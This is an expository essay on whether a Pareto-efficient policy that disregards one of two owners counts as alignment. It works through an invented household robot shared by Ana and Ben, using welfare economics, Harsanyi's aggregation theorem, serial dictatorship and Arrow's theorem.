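# Does a Pareto-efficient outcome that ignores one party count as alignment?

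## The question and a worked case

An outcome is Pareto efficient if every available change that would benefit one party would harm another. Economists have used this test for more than a century to judge markets, taxes and trade policy. AI researchers have since applied it to machines that act for several people at once. That makes it relevant to alignment, which roughly means getting a machine to do what the people it serves want.

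Pareto efficiency is an easy test to pass. Suppose a machine does everything that one of its two owners wants and nothing that the other wants. This arrangement is Pareto-efficient if any concession to the neglected owner would make the favoured owner worse off. The question is whether such a machine counts as aligned.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, introduces the general problem with two cases. In one, a couple buys a domestic robot and gives it conflicting commands. In the other, two nations, allies or adversaries, must decide whether to jointly deploy one extremely powerful AI system. Critch supposes that the problem of aligning a machine with one person is already solved, and asks how to "align" a system that serves several. Because he expects people to keep disagreeing about ethics, he looks for policies the parties could negotiate rather than an ethical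 principle to settle the matter. If negotiation fails, the parties may each get their own machine. The couple's conflict would then continue through their robots, and the nations would drift into an arms race that leaves each less time for safety. Critch assumes that the parties will seek a Pareto-efficient policy, but many policies meet that condition, and some look very bad to one party.

### Ana, Ben and the robot

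In an invented case, Ana and Ben own a household robot. Ana restores furniture and wants the robot in her workshop, while Ben grows vegetables and wants it in the garden. The robot must follow one of five policies.

| Policy | What the robot does | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Works in the workshop all day and never does anything for Ben | 10 | 0 |
| Q | Works in the workshop by day and in the garden in the evening, when Ana has little left for it to do | 9 | 5 |
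| R | Gives the garden the better part of the day and the workshop the rest | 6 | 7 |
| S | Works in the garden all day and never does anything for Ana | 0 | 9 |
| T | Changes jobs every half hour and loses much of the day to walking back and forth and cleaning its tools | 5 | 3 |

A utility is a number that represents how strongly a party prefers an outcome, and its meaning comes from how the party ranks lotteries, which are random choices among policies. The robot may use a lottery to pick its policy. In Critch's version of the set-up, it draws a random number once, before it acts, and then keeps to the policy selected. The utility of a lottery is the average of its policies' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, so a fair coin toss between P and S has a utility of 5 for Ana and 4.5 for Ben. Ana's 9 for Q means that she is indifferent between Q and a lottery with a 9/10 chance of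 P and a 1/10 chance of S. Ben's 5 for Q means that he is indifferent between Q and a lottery with a 5/9 chance of S and a 4/9 chance of P.

The zero point and unit of each column are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by a hundred, or adding fifty to each, would not change the preferences they describe. So the table doesn't show that Ana enjoys P (10) more than Ben enjoys S (9), or that the two zeros stand for equal misery. Endriss (2010) argues in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that it is reasonable to say that someone likes chocolate more than potatoes, but much less clearly reasonable to say that they like chocolate more than someone else likes pumpkin pie.

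### Running the test

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. When the change from outcome A to outcome B would be a Pareto improvement, B *dominates* A. In symbols, $u_i(A) \le u_i(B)$ for every party $i$, with a strict inequality for at least one of them. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no available outcome dominates it. (There is also a weak form of efficiency, which rules out only those changes that make every party strictly better off.)

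T is not Pareto-efficient. Q gives Ana 9 instead of 5 and Ben 5 instead of 3. R is also better than T for both. Even the coin toss between P and S dominates T, since Ana still gets 5 on average and Ben gets 4.5.

The other four policies pass:

- P is efficient because no other policy gives Ana as much as 10, so every departure from P costs her something.
- S is efficient for the same reason with the names exchanged: no other policy gives Ben 9.
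- Q is efficient because only P gives Ana at least 9, and P leaves Ben with nothing.
- R is efficient because only P and Q give Ana at least 6, and both give Ben less than 7.

These results still hold if the robot can choose by lottery. Without Q, the best lottery for Ben that still gives Ana 9 mixes P and R at three to one, which gives him 1.75. Without R, the best lottery for Ben that still gives Ana 6 mixes Q and S at two to one, which gives him about 6.3, less than the 7 he gets from R.

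Ana's column alone is enough to show that P is Pareto-efficient. Endriss makes the same point about dividing goods, where giving everything to one person is efficient whenever that person always wants more. A *degenerate outcome* is a Pareto-efficient outcome that somebody has chosen without regard to one party's wishes. P is the example used from here on.

### Efficient and improved

Suppose the robot currently runs T, and somebody proposes switching to P because P is efficient and T is not. Both claims are true, but Ben would still be right to object, because the switch takes him from 3 to 0.

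The proposal depends on confusing two comparisons. Efficiency compares an outcome with every available alternative, while a Pareto improvement compares a proposed outcome with the present one. P, Q, R and S are all efficient policies. Moving from T to Q or R is a Pareto improvement, but moving from T to P or S makes someone worse off. A Pareto improvement can also lead to an inefficient outcome. Replacing T with the coin toss between P and S is a Pareto improvement, but the coin toss is inefficient because R gives both Ana and Ben more.

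Dominance ranks only two of the ten pairs that the five policies form, placing Q above T and R above T. It does not rank P against T or Q, although in a change from P to Q, Ana loses one of the ten points that separate her best and worst policies, and Ben gains five of the nine that separate his.

Careful writers word this in ways that make the mistake easy. Miller (1998), in *Pareto principle*, writes that the principle "tells us to move from Pareto-inefficient to Pareto-efficient states". Taken literally, that means the robot should move from T to P, but Miller's example shows that he means something narrower. In it, a group shares out a basket of fruit, and its members then exchange apples, peaches and cherries for as long as some of them can gain without anyone losing. No sequence of such exchanges would lead from T to P.

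The starting point therefore matters a good deal to anyone who accepts only Pareto improvements. They will refuse to switch the robot from T to P, but if it already runs P, they will refuse to switch it to anything else, because even Q would leave Ana worse off.

There is some dispute about how much moral weight economists give the test. A peer reviewer of *Equity and the Pareto Principle* doubted that any economist treats it as a reason to carry out a policy, because it concerns efficiency and not equity or merit. The paper replies that there are still signs of economists doing so. The test's history suggests why it has been hard to keep the efficiency reading separate from the moral one.

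### Where the criterion comes from

Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923) was an Italian engineer turned economist and a supporter of free trade who wanted to prove that free competition served society best. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, describes several of his attempts. In 1894 Pareto expressed each person's satisfaction as a quantity of one common good and added up the results. The economists Maffeo Pantaleoni and Enrico Barone objected that different people's satisfactions cannot be summed. Pareto called what he was trying to measure "ophelimity", the power of a thing to satisfy somebody's desire, which he distinguished from its power to do that person good.

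He rebuilt the argument around changes. If a change raises everyone's ophelimity, society should carry on in the same direction. If some people gain and others lose, one can still ask whether the gainers could make up the losers' losses in goods. In 1902, during a quarrel with the mathematician Gaetano Scorza, he stated the condition for an optimum formally:

$$\frac{d\Phi_1}{\varphi_{1a}} + \frac{d\Phi_2}{\varphi_{2a}} + \dots = 0$$

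Here $d\Phi_1$ is the change in the first person's total ophelimity, and $\varphi_{1a}$ is the ophelimity they would get from a little more of good $a$. Dividing $d\Phi_1$ by $\varphi_{1a}$ converts the change in satisfaction into an amount of good $a$, so the sum adds amounts of a good rather than different people's satisfaction. Pareto's *Manual of Political Economy* (1906) gives the version still used in textbooks, in which an optimum is a position from which any small movement benefits some people and harms others.

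In *The Theorems of Welfare Economics*, Blaug says the theorem that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient positions really began that same year, but Mornati finds Pareto already arguing for it in 1902.

Pareto wanted to prove that competition was best, but could not. He conceded in the 1902 paper that a tyrant could force traders to the same result as competition, and by the *Manual* he had concluded that pure economics could not decide between private property and collectivism. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell went further, and his objection to markets is the same as the complaint about P. There are infinitely many Pareto-efficient ways to share out an economy's goods, and he denied that the one competition produces must be "satisfactory from a social point of view" (quoted in the HET Website's *The Paretian System*).

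The criterion became central to economics in the 1930s, largely because economists had abandoned the alternatives. Utilitarians had judged policies by the sum of everyone's utility, which requires comparing utility between people. Those comparisons usually assumed that people have equal capacities for satisfaction, and Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no scientific fact supported this assumption. Economists who agreed with him had only the Pareto principle left. It does not rank policies that help some people and hurt others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that most public policies hurt somebody. Roy Harrod complained in 1938 that an economist who followed Robbins strictly could not even defend the repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's tariffs on imported grain, because repeal had hurt the producers.

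In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way out that resembles Pareto's own reasoning about compensation. On Kaldor's version, a change is an improvement if the gainers *could* compensate the losers. Suppose the robot switches from T to P, and that once it runs P, Ana could bring about Q by lending it to Ben in the evenings. She would keep 9 and Ben would have 5, which is better for both than T. The change to P therefore passes Kaldor's test, even though Ana doesn't have to lend Ben the robot and he has 0 if she keeps it to herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if the gainers do compensate the losers, the ordinary Pareto test is enough, and if they don't, the mere possibility of compensation is little comfort to the losers. Kaldor's test can also rank each of two outcomes above the other.

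### Why people who choose for others like it

Still, anyone who has to choose on behalf of several parties has good reasons to start with Pareto efficiency. The designer of Ana and Ben's robot does not have to decide whether a restored chair means more to Ana than a row of beans means to Ben. Endriss points out that the condition can be stated using only each party's ranking of the outcomes, without measuring how strongly they prefer one to another. If the outcomes include lotteries, the parties would have to rank those too.

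The other attraction is unanimity. If the robot runs T and somebody proposes Q, neither owner's preferences give them a reason to refuse. Wicksell saw the value of this despite his doubts about markets, and Blaug reports that he based an essay about just taxation on the idea that unanimity can define an optimum without comparisons between people. Unanimity matters even more in Critch's case of the two nations, because either nation can walk away and build its own machine. Endriss calls the criterion "very convincing" and, a few lines later, "very weak", and I think both are fair.

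Ana and Ben agree that T should be replaced, but they do not agree on P, which Ben ranks last. What both owners want is therefore a reason to replace T with Q or R, but not with P.

### Two questions about P

Whether P is aligned depends on what "aligned" means when a machine has two owners. One could argue that a robot that serves Ana perfectly is aligned with Ana, and that Ben's complaint is about fairness. One could also argue that a robot with two owners cannot be aligned while it disregards one of them.

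Whether or not P counts as aligned, we can ask what would have to be added to efficiency to exclude it. Someone who calls P aligned may still want to rule it out as unfair, and someone who calls it misaligned must still give Ben a criterion that excludes it and a way to choose among the remaining policies. An added criterion may also exclude Q or S, and it may require facts that are not in the table, such as what Ana and Ben would each have had without the robot, or how a point of Endriss's "utility" for one person compares with a point for another.

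## What Pareto efficiency allows

P passes the test because it is Ana's sole favourite, however bad it is for Ben. It would still pass if Ben's utility under P were minus a thousand, or if Ana and Ben shared the robot with a hundred neighbours who all ranked P last.

Ben's wishes can make a difference only where Ana is indifferent. Suppose that under a sixth policy, P′, the robot works in the workshop all day, as in P, and then parks overnight on Ben's seedlings. Ana doesn't care where it spends the night, so the utilities are (10, −1). P′ harms Ben without benefiting Ana. Whether it counts as efficient depends on the version of the test.

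### Weak, strong and proper efficiency

P′ is weakly efficient because no alternative gives Ana more than 10, so none can be strictly better for both owners. A policy worth (10, −1000) would be weakly efficient for the same reason.

The strong version of Pareto efficiency, used so far, excludes P′ because P dominates it. Under P, Ana still has her 10 and Ben keeps his seedlings. Anyone programming the robot to be strongly efficient must therefore consider Ben's preferences, but only to break ties between policies that Ana likes equally. P fully meets this requirement because it is the best policy for Ben among those that give Ana 10.

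*Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization* (Geoffrion 1967), a RAND Corporation memorandum that became a journal article in 1968, defines a stricter version of Pareto efficiency. Geoffrion was writing for Air Force planners who had to judge a system by several criteria that they could not reduce to one, but the same mathematics applies when each criterion is a person's utility. His version excludes efficient points where a small move improves one criterion with almost no loss to the others, and where the ratio of gain to loss grows without limit as the move gets smaller.

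Write $f_i(x)$ for the score of option $x$ on criterion $i$. An efficient option $x^0$ is *properly efficient* if there is a fixed number $M$ such that, whenever another option $x$ does better than $x^0$ on some criterion $i$,

$$\frac{f_i(x) - f_i(x^0)}{f_j(x^0) - f_j(x)} \le M$$

for at least one criterion $j$ on which $x$ does worse. With only two parties, this means that one party's gain is never more than $M$ times the other's loss.

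P is also properly efficient. Only Ben can gain from a move away from P. Moving to Q raises his utility by 5 and lowers Ana's by 1, a ratio of 5. The ratio is 7/4 for R, 9/10 for S and 3/5 for T. No lottery among the policies can have a ratio above 5, so $M = 5$ is large enough. Different numbers in the table would have changed $M$ but not the result. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that every efficient solution to a linear problem is properly efficient, and choosing a lottery over a finite list of policies is a linear problem because the utility of a lottery is a weighted average.

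P can fail to be properly efficient only if the robot's time can vary continuously. Suppose Ana could lend the robot to Ben for any number of evening hours $h$ from zero to five, giving her a utility of $10 - h^2/25$ and him a utility of $h$. P is then no loan, with utilities (10, 0), and Q is a five-hour loan, with utilities (9, 5). A one-hour loan lowers Ana's utility by 0.04 and raises Ben's by 1, so he gains 25 times what she loses. With a six-minute loan, he gains 250 times what she loses. P is still efficient, because any loan lowers Ana's utility, but it is no longer properly efficient.

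Geoffrion thought such a point plainly undesirable to a planner who still wants more of the criterion that could gain. That planner was trading off his own criteria, but here Ben gains and Ana loses, so calling P undesirable requires assuming some rate at which a loss to her can be weighed against a gain to him. Any finite rate will do, so the comparison between people is very modest. Ruling out P also does very little for Ben. Geoffrion points out that, under conditions the evening loans satisfy, properly efficient outcomes come arbitrarily close to any improperly efficient one. For example, a loan of six minutes, or even six seconds, is properly efficient.

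### Efficient policies as weighted sums

Efficiency also has a description in terms of weights, which shows how much priority each party gets. Critch uses it for a machine that serves two players. His Definition 2 calls a policy $\pi$ Pareto optimal if, for any other policy $\pi'$,

$$E_1(\pi) \ge E_1(\pi') \quad \text{or} \quad E_2(\pi) \ge E_2(\pi').$$

Here $E_1(\pi)$ is the utility that player 1 expects from $\pi$, and $E_2(\pi)$ is the utility that player 2 expects. (Each player's expectation uses that player's own beliefs, and when those beliefs differ Critch finds that priorities must shift over time. Ana and Ben agree about what the robot will do.)

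The "or" makes this the weak version of Pareto optimality. Definition 2 excludes a policy only if some alternative is strictly better for both players. No alternative is better for Ana than P′, so P′ qualifies. In his introduction, Critch describes Pareto-optimal policies as ones that cannot be improved for one player without sacrifice by another. P′ does not fit that description, because switching to P would help Ben without making Ana worse off.

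Critch's Lemma 3 connects Definition 2 with weights. A policy is Pareto optimal in his sense if and only if there are weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, each zero or more and adding up to 1, such that the policy maximises

$$w_1E_1(\pi) + w_2E_2(\pi).$$

One half of the lemma is easy to prove. If a policy maximises such a sum, no alternative can be strictly better for both players. At least one weight is positive, so an alternative that was strictly better for both would have a higher sum.

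The other half requires a graph that plots each policy as a point, with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. Because the robot can choose by lottery, it can also reach every point on the straight line between any two policies. For the original five policies, the attainable points fill a pentagon with corners at P, Q, R, S and T. The pentagon is *convex*, meaning that a line between any two of its points stays inside it.

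For any chosen point that is Pareto optimal in Critch's sense, the points strictly better for both owners form a quarter of the plane, stretching up and to the right without limit. By assumption, this region doesn't overlap the pentagon. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, and here it must pass through the chosen point, which lies on the edge of both. The line has the form $w_1x + w_2y = c$, and the sum is higher on the side containing the better-for-both region. Neither weight can be negative, because otherwise moving far enough right or up within that region would bring the sum below $c$. The whole pentagon lies on the other side of the line, so no attainable point has a higher sum than the chosen one.

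At P, one such line is vertical. It corresponds to the weights (1, 0), under which the robot maximises Ana's utility and ignores Ben's. Critch's lemma permits these weights. His definition requires this, because no other weights select P′. If Ben's utility has any weight, P scores higher than P′.

This result depends on allowing lotteries. Suppose the robot could not randomise, and a policy was worth 3 to Ana and 7.5 to Ben. The policy would be efficient, since R gives Ben less and S gives Ana nothing. Yet no weights would select it, because R has a higher weighted sum when Ben's share of the weight is small, and S does when it is large. If the robot can toss a coin between R and S, the policy is no longer efficient, because the coin toss gives Ana 3 and Ben 8 on average.

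If a robot's designer insists on positive weights for both owners, that rules out P′ but still allows P, so the robot need not take Ben seriously. Geoffrion proves that any option that maximises a sum with strictly positive weights is properly efficient. If the options form a convex set and the criteria are concave (roughly, gains never accelerate), the converse also holds, and every properly efficient option maximises some such sum. P is properly efficient, so there are positive weights for both owners that select it.

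### Harsanyi's theorem

So far the weights have merely described a policy that somebody has already picked. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived them from a theory of how to judge policies. His theorem concerns an evaluator who ranks all the available lotteries on behalf of a group. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, states it in a sentence: if the individuals and the evaluator all have von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions, and a Pareto condition holds, then the evaluator's function is affine in those of the individuals. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is the kind that Ana and Ben have. "Affine" means that the evaluator's utility $u_0$ is a weighted sum plus a constant:

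$$u_0(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_Nu_N(x) + b$$

It may seem surprising that a sum should follow from such thin assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show where it comes from with an example about fruit. Two people both like coconuts least. One is to get an apple and the other a strawberry, and the evaluator wants to know how good that is. Consider two bets on a fair coin:

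- On heads the first person gets an apple and the second a strawberry. On tails both get coconuts.
- On heads the first person gets an apple and the second a coconut. On tails the first gets a coconut and the second a strawberry.

The first person has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in either bet. The second has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has any reason to prefer one bet to the other, so by the Pareto condition the bets are equally good. Let the evaluator's utility be zero when both people get coconuts. The first bet is then worth half the value of "apple and strawberry", and the second is worth half the value of "apple and coconut" plus half the value of "coconut and strawberry". It follows that

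$$V(\text{apple, strawberry}) = V(\text{apple, coconut}) + V(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

If the second person gets a coconut whatever happens, the Pareto condition requires the evaluator to follow the first person's preferences. So $V(\text{apple, coconut})$ is the first person's utility for an apple multiplied by a constant, which is the first person's weight. In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, this weight equals the value the evaluator puts on giving the first person the best fruit and the second person the worst.

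The Pareto condition and expected utility theory imply a weighted sum of utilities, but the evaluator supplies the weights. Someone who sees a great deal of good in Ana getting her favourite policy, and hardly any in Ben getting his, can satisfy every assumption of the theorem.

The assumptions do restrict the *signs* of the weights, to an extent that depends on the Pareto condition adopted. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove a general version in which a stronger unanimity condition restricts the signs. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, distinguishes three conditions, using the economist John Weymark's terminology. The table applies them to Ana and Ben, with P′ among the options.

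| Condition | What it requires of the evaluator | Weights | An evaluator who satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Indifference between two options whenever both owners are indifferent | Any sign | Weights (−1, −1): wants both owners to do badly and chooses T |
| Semistrong Pareto | Ranking one option at least as high as another whenever both owners do | Zero or more | Weights (1, 0): follows Ana alone and is indifferent between P and P′ |
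| Strong Pareto | The semistrong condition, plus a strict preference whenever one owner has one and the other doesn't object | Above zero | Weights (0.9, 0.1): prefers P to P′, and also P to Q |

Harsanyi used Pareto indifference in 1955 and, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, suggested the strong condition in a footnote. The weak Pareto condition requires the evaluator to prefer one option to another if everyone strictly prefers it. *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993) examines how the theorem changes when this condition replaces Pareto indifference. The weak condition cannot guarantee everyone a positive weight. Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, gives a simple example in which a group puts its members in a fixed order and always adopts the first member's preferences. When everyone strictly prefers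 one option, the first member does too, so the weak condition holds.

Strong Pareto is the only condition in the table that guarantees Ben a positive weight. The evaluator in that row satisfies strong Pareto but still ranks P above Q, because P scores 9 and Q scores 8.6.

This still holds if the evaluator respects unanimity only approximately. Nascimento considers an evaluator who may rank an option below an alternative that nobody prefers, as long as the error is at most $\epsilon$ on the evaluator's own scale. Such an evaluator's utility function is within $\epsilon/2$ of a weighted sum with weights of zero or more. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, P leads Q by 0.4 in that sum. Differences from the sum can reduce this lead by at most $\epsilon$, so P stays ahead for any $\epsilon$ below 0.4.

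### How much weight Ben needs

For the robot we can work out exactly how much weight Ben needs before P loses. Let $w$ be his share of the total weight, so that Ana's share is $1 - w$. P then scores $10(1-w)$ and Q scores $9(1-w) + 5w$. P comes out ahead when

$$10(1-w) > 9(1-w) + 5w.$$

Subtracting $9(1-w)$ from both sides leaves $1 - w > 5w$, so P beats Q whenever $w < 1/6$. P beats R whenever $w < 4/11$, S whenever $w < 10/19$, and T whenever $w < 5/8$. These three limits are all higher than 1/6, so the robot runs P whenever Ben's share of the weight is less than a sixth. At exactly one sixth, P and Q tie, and so does every lottery between them.

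The same arithmetic gives the rest of the range:

| Ben's share of the weight | Policy with the highest sum | Utilities (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/6 | P | (10, 0) |
| Between 1/6 and 3/5 | Q | (9, 5) |
| Between 3/5 and 3/4 | R | (6, 7) |
| More than 3/4 | S | (0, 9) |

A positive weight therefore guarantees Ben much less than it seems to. With 15 per cent of the weight he gets the same as he would with none, and with 17 per cent he gets 5. Ana faces the same risk, because if her weight falls below a quarter, the robot runs S and she gets nothing.

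These jumps occur because the pentagon has corners. Many lines can touch it at P without cutting through it, from the vertical line to the line along the edge between P and Q. Each line represents a different pair of weights. The edge falls by 5 for every 1 it moves to the right, so P scores highest as long as Ana's weight is more than five times Ben's.

Five is also the number $M$ from the test for proper efficiency. Suppose an outcome is one party's favourite, and moving away from it never gains the other party more than $M$ times what the favoured party loses. Then that outcome has the highest weighted sum until the neglected party's share of the weight reaches $1/(1+M)$. If Q were worth 1000 to Ben instead of 5, his threshold would fall to 1/1001. So the result of a weighted sum depends on how much is at stake for him, unlike the result of the bare efficiency test. But however much is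 at stake, a small enough positive weight leaves the outcome unchanged.

Ben would do slightly better if Ana could lend the robot for any length of time. Under the utilities assumed earlier for the evening loans, any positive weight gets him some time with the robot, because Ana loses almost nothing by giving up the first few minutes. With one per cent of the weight, he would have it for about seven and a half minutes an evening. It would be hard to argue that this robot takes his wishes seriously while one that runs P does not.

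The figure of one sixth is meaningful only relative to the units in the table. If we multiplied all of Ben's utilities by a hundred, his preferences would be the same but the threshold would be 1/501, so a weight of one sixth doesn't mean one sixth of the robot's concern. Equal weights also depend on the units. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, since the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, one can always choose scales that have the weights built in and then add up the utilities. If we multiply Ana's utilities by ten, P is worth 100 in total and Q is worth 95, so an evaluator who gives both owners a weight of one will choose P.

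For this reason, scholars dispute how strongly Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise everyone's total well-being, counting each person equally. Mongin notes that Amartya Sen and others objected to Harsanyi using the theorem to argue for that view. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend a closer connection by showing that, under further assumptions, an evaluator who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted sum of the same utilities a utilitarian would add. They acknowledge that they do not show that the weights are equal. Equal weights on a properly justified common scale might well protect Ben, but the Pareto condition does not establish the scale or the equal weights.

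### Efficiency as a necessary condition

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Sen remarked that a society can be Pareto-optimal and still be disgusting. Some people can live in luxury while others are close to starving, and the economy is still Pareto-optimal as long as nobody can help the starving without cutting into the pleasures of the rich.

A defender of the criterion can accept all of this and reply that efficiency was only meant as a necessary condition. The robot's designer must rule out T but doesn't have to choose P. People who use the criterion often treat it this way. Geoffrion's preface presents the analysis of efficient points as a way to combine mathematics with human judgment, and the planners still have to choose among those points. Critch likewise leaves each player's priority to negotiation.

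I think the reply is correct as far as it goes. Requiring the robot to be efficient is consistent with also requiring it to do something for Ben, and Q shows that it can do both. Sen's remark is an objection to requiring only efficiency, which the defender does not propose.

But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that efficiency is evidence that the robot served both owners. Suppose Ben learns only that the robot's policy is efficient. For every utility between 0 and 9, some efficient policy or lottery gives him exactly that much. He now knows that Ana could not have more without his having less, but this is reassuring only if he already has something.

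The reply also means that a designer cannot install an efficient policy and settle priorities later, because by Lemma 3 every efficient policy already maximises some weighted sum. A designer who installs P acts as though Ana's weight were at least five times Ben's, on the scales in the table, even if nobody discussed weights. *Beyond Pareto Optimality* (Ng, 1982) describes economists who scorned comparisons of utility between people as value judgments mixed into science. Such economists could decline to rank P against Q, but a robot's owners have to run one or the other. Ng's subtitle states his own view that judgments about distribution need utilities that can be compared between people.

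## What it means for a party's wishes to be ignored

Choosing a policy without regard to Ben's wishes can mean several things. If Ben complains that the robot ignores him, he may mean any of these:

- He does badly: the robot's policy is low in his ranking.
- His utility has zero weight: the robot maximises a weighted sum that leaves him out.
- He has no influence: the robot would run the same policy whatever he wanted.
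- He has no voice: nobody asked him, and he took no part in choosing the policy.

All four are true if Ana sets up the robot while Ben is out and tells it to do whatever she likes best, but each can also be true without the other three.

### Four complaints that come apart

Suppose both owners report their utilities and the robot gives Ben's 15 per cent of the weight. He needs a sixth for the robot to choose Q, so it runs P and he does badly. Yet his utility has some weight, he took part, and his wishes could have changed the result. If Q had been worth 6 to him instead of 5, Q would have scored 8.55 against 8.5 for P.

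Now suppose Ana goes away for a month and doesn't care what the robot does in the meantime. The robot maximises her utility alone and lets Ben settle any ties. Every policy ties, so Ben picks S and gets his 9. He does very well even though his utility has zero weight.

A party can also have no influence and still be content. Imagine that Ben has given up gardening and now sells the chairs Ana restores, so P is his favourite. He reports his utilities on a scale from 0 to 9, and the robot gives them 5 per cent of the weight. He could move the robot from P to Q only by rating Q more than 19 points above P, which his scale doesn't allow, and the other policies would need an even bigger lead. The robot therefore runs P whatever he reports. Ben's wishes made no difference, even though he took part, his utility has a positive weight and he gets exactly what he wants.

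Finally, the manufacturer might watch Ben in his garden for a month, estimate his utilities and give them the same weight as Ana's. The robot then runs Q, which is worth 5 to him. If he hadn't cared about vegetables, it would have run P. Ben's utilities have weight and influence the robot's choice, and he does reasonably well, but nobody consulted him.

*power and luck* (2012) quotes the political theorist Brian Barry, who defines luck as "the probability of getting what you want without trying" and decisiveness as the amount by which trying raises that probability. The Ben who wants P has as much luck as possible but no decisiveness. That lack will matter to him if his wishes change, for example if he takes up gardening again.

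### Why the outcome cannot show it

Influence depends on what would have happened if Ben had wanted something else. It is therefore a property of a *choice rule*, a procedure that selects an outcome for every possible combination of the parties' preferences. Write $f(u_1, u_2)$ for the policy that a rule selects when Ana's utilities are $u_1$ and Ben's are $u_2$. The rule ignores Ben completely if

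$$f(u_1, u_2) = f(u_1, u_2')$$

for all possible $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_2'$. In other words, changing Ben's preferences never changes the policy.

Somebody who knows the original table of utilities and sees the robot run P cannot tell whether its rule ignores Ben. Both "run Ana's favourite" and a weighted sum with 15 per cent for Ben give P, but only the first ignores him. A good outcome also doesn't prove that the rule takes the owners' wishes into account. A robot that cannot take orders and was built to spend its days in workshops and its evenings in gardens would run Q and ignore both owners.

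The same argument works for any outcome. One rule selects it whatever the parties want, and so ignores Ben. Another selects it given their actual preferences but would select something else if Ben's were different. The two rules agree in the only case observed, so no test of that outcome can tell them apart, whether for efficiency, equality or anything else. Ben would have to change his stated wishes, with Ana's held fixed, and see whether the robot did anything different. If its policy changed even once, that would show that the rule doesn't ignore him. To show that the rule does ignore him, he would have to try every combination of his and Ana's wishes or read the program.

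This also means P is degenerate only because of how somebody chose it. If Ben sells chairs and the robot runs P because both owners want it to, P isn't degenerate.

### Dictatorship and serial dictatorship

Ana is a *dictator* if the rule always selects one of her favourite policies, whatever Ben's preferences are. This definition doesn't specify which policy is selected when she has several favourites. A *serial dictatorship* chooses among them by taking the parties in a fixed order. The first party keeps only the outcomes she likes best, the second keeps only his favourites among those, and so on.

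If Ana chooses first and P′ is an option, she keeps P and P′, which are each worth 10 to her. Ben then chooses P, because he would rather the robot didn't park on his seedlings. If P′ isn't an option, Ana keeps only P, and Ben has nothing to decide.

This procedure is easy to get wrong. *New descriptions of serial dictatorship for object allocation with indifferences* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2024) discusses a common version in which each person in turn takes one favourite object and breaks ties arbitrarily. Graduates of the US Naval Academy choose their first ships this way. In one of the paper's examples, the first of three people doesn't care which object he gets and takes object 1, which the second person wanted most. The second takes object 2, the third person's favourite, and the third is left with object 3. If the first person had taken object 3, the others would both have had their favourites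 and he would have been no worse off.

Striking out only the outcomes one likes less avoids the problem, as Sandholtz and Tai prove. Suppose some outcome Y dominates the selected outcome X. The first person in the order who strictly prefers Y would have kept it if it had still been available, so somebody earlier must have struck it out. But people strike out only what they like less than something they could keep, so that earlier person would be worse off with Y than with X, which means Y doesn't dominate X.

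A serial dictatorship is always strongly efficient, although it consults Ben only to break Ana's ties. Any rule that is strongly efficient for every combination of preferences must consult him at least that much, so it cannot ignore him completely. But if Ana never has a tie for her top choice, the robot never needs to hear from Ben.

An advantage of serial dictatorship is that nobody can gain by lying. Under the weighted sum with 15 per cent for Ben, he could have got Q by claiming it was worth 6 to him. This is a general difficulty for rules that respond to more than one person. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a rule uses the parties' rankings to select a single outcome without a lottery, and can reach at least three outcomes, then either it has a dictator or somebody can sometimes gain by lying.

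A serial dictatorship doesn't always treat the people at the end of the list badly, either. If everyone wants a different object, they all get their favourites. *Serial dictatorship and Pareto optimality* reports that when each person is to receive exactly one object, an allocation is Pareto-optimal if and only if some serial dictatorship produces it. So if students swap rooms until no further exchange would help, some strict order of priority would have given them the same rooms. This equivalence doesn't hold for the robot, which runs P if Ana comes first and S if Ben does. Q and R are efficient, but neither order leads to them.

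### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951 shows that dictatorship is hard to avoid if a rule must rank all the outcomes and may use only the parties' own rankings. Arrow called such a rule a "social welfare function", but "ranking rule" is clearer here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions on it:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of individual rankings.
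- Social ordering: it always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the rule respects unanimous strict preferences.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: how the rule ranks two outcomes depends only on how each party ranks those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no party whose strict preferences the rule always follows.

If there are more than two outcomes, no rule satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. If three people rank three outcomes as ABC, BCA and CAB, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

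With only two owners, any ranking rule for the robot that satisfies the first four conditions must make either Ana or Ben a dictator. The other owner can then affect the ranking only when the dictator is indifferent. Weighted sums avoid this because they use the strength of each owner's preferences. Arrow excluded that information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

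Non-dictatorship comes close to guaranteeing that everybody counts when there are only two owners. If a rule that satisfies unrestricted domain and weak Pareto ignored Ben, its ranking would depend only on Ana's. When she strictly prefers one policy to another, weak Pareto requires the rule to follow her if Ben agrees. Since his preferences make no difference, the rule must also follow her if he disagrees, which makes her a dictator.

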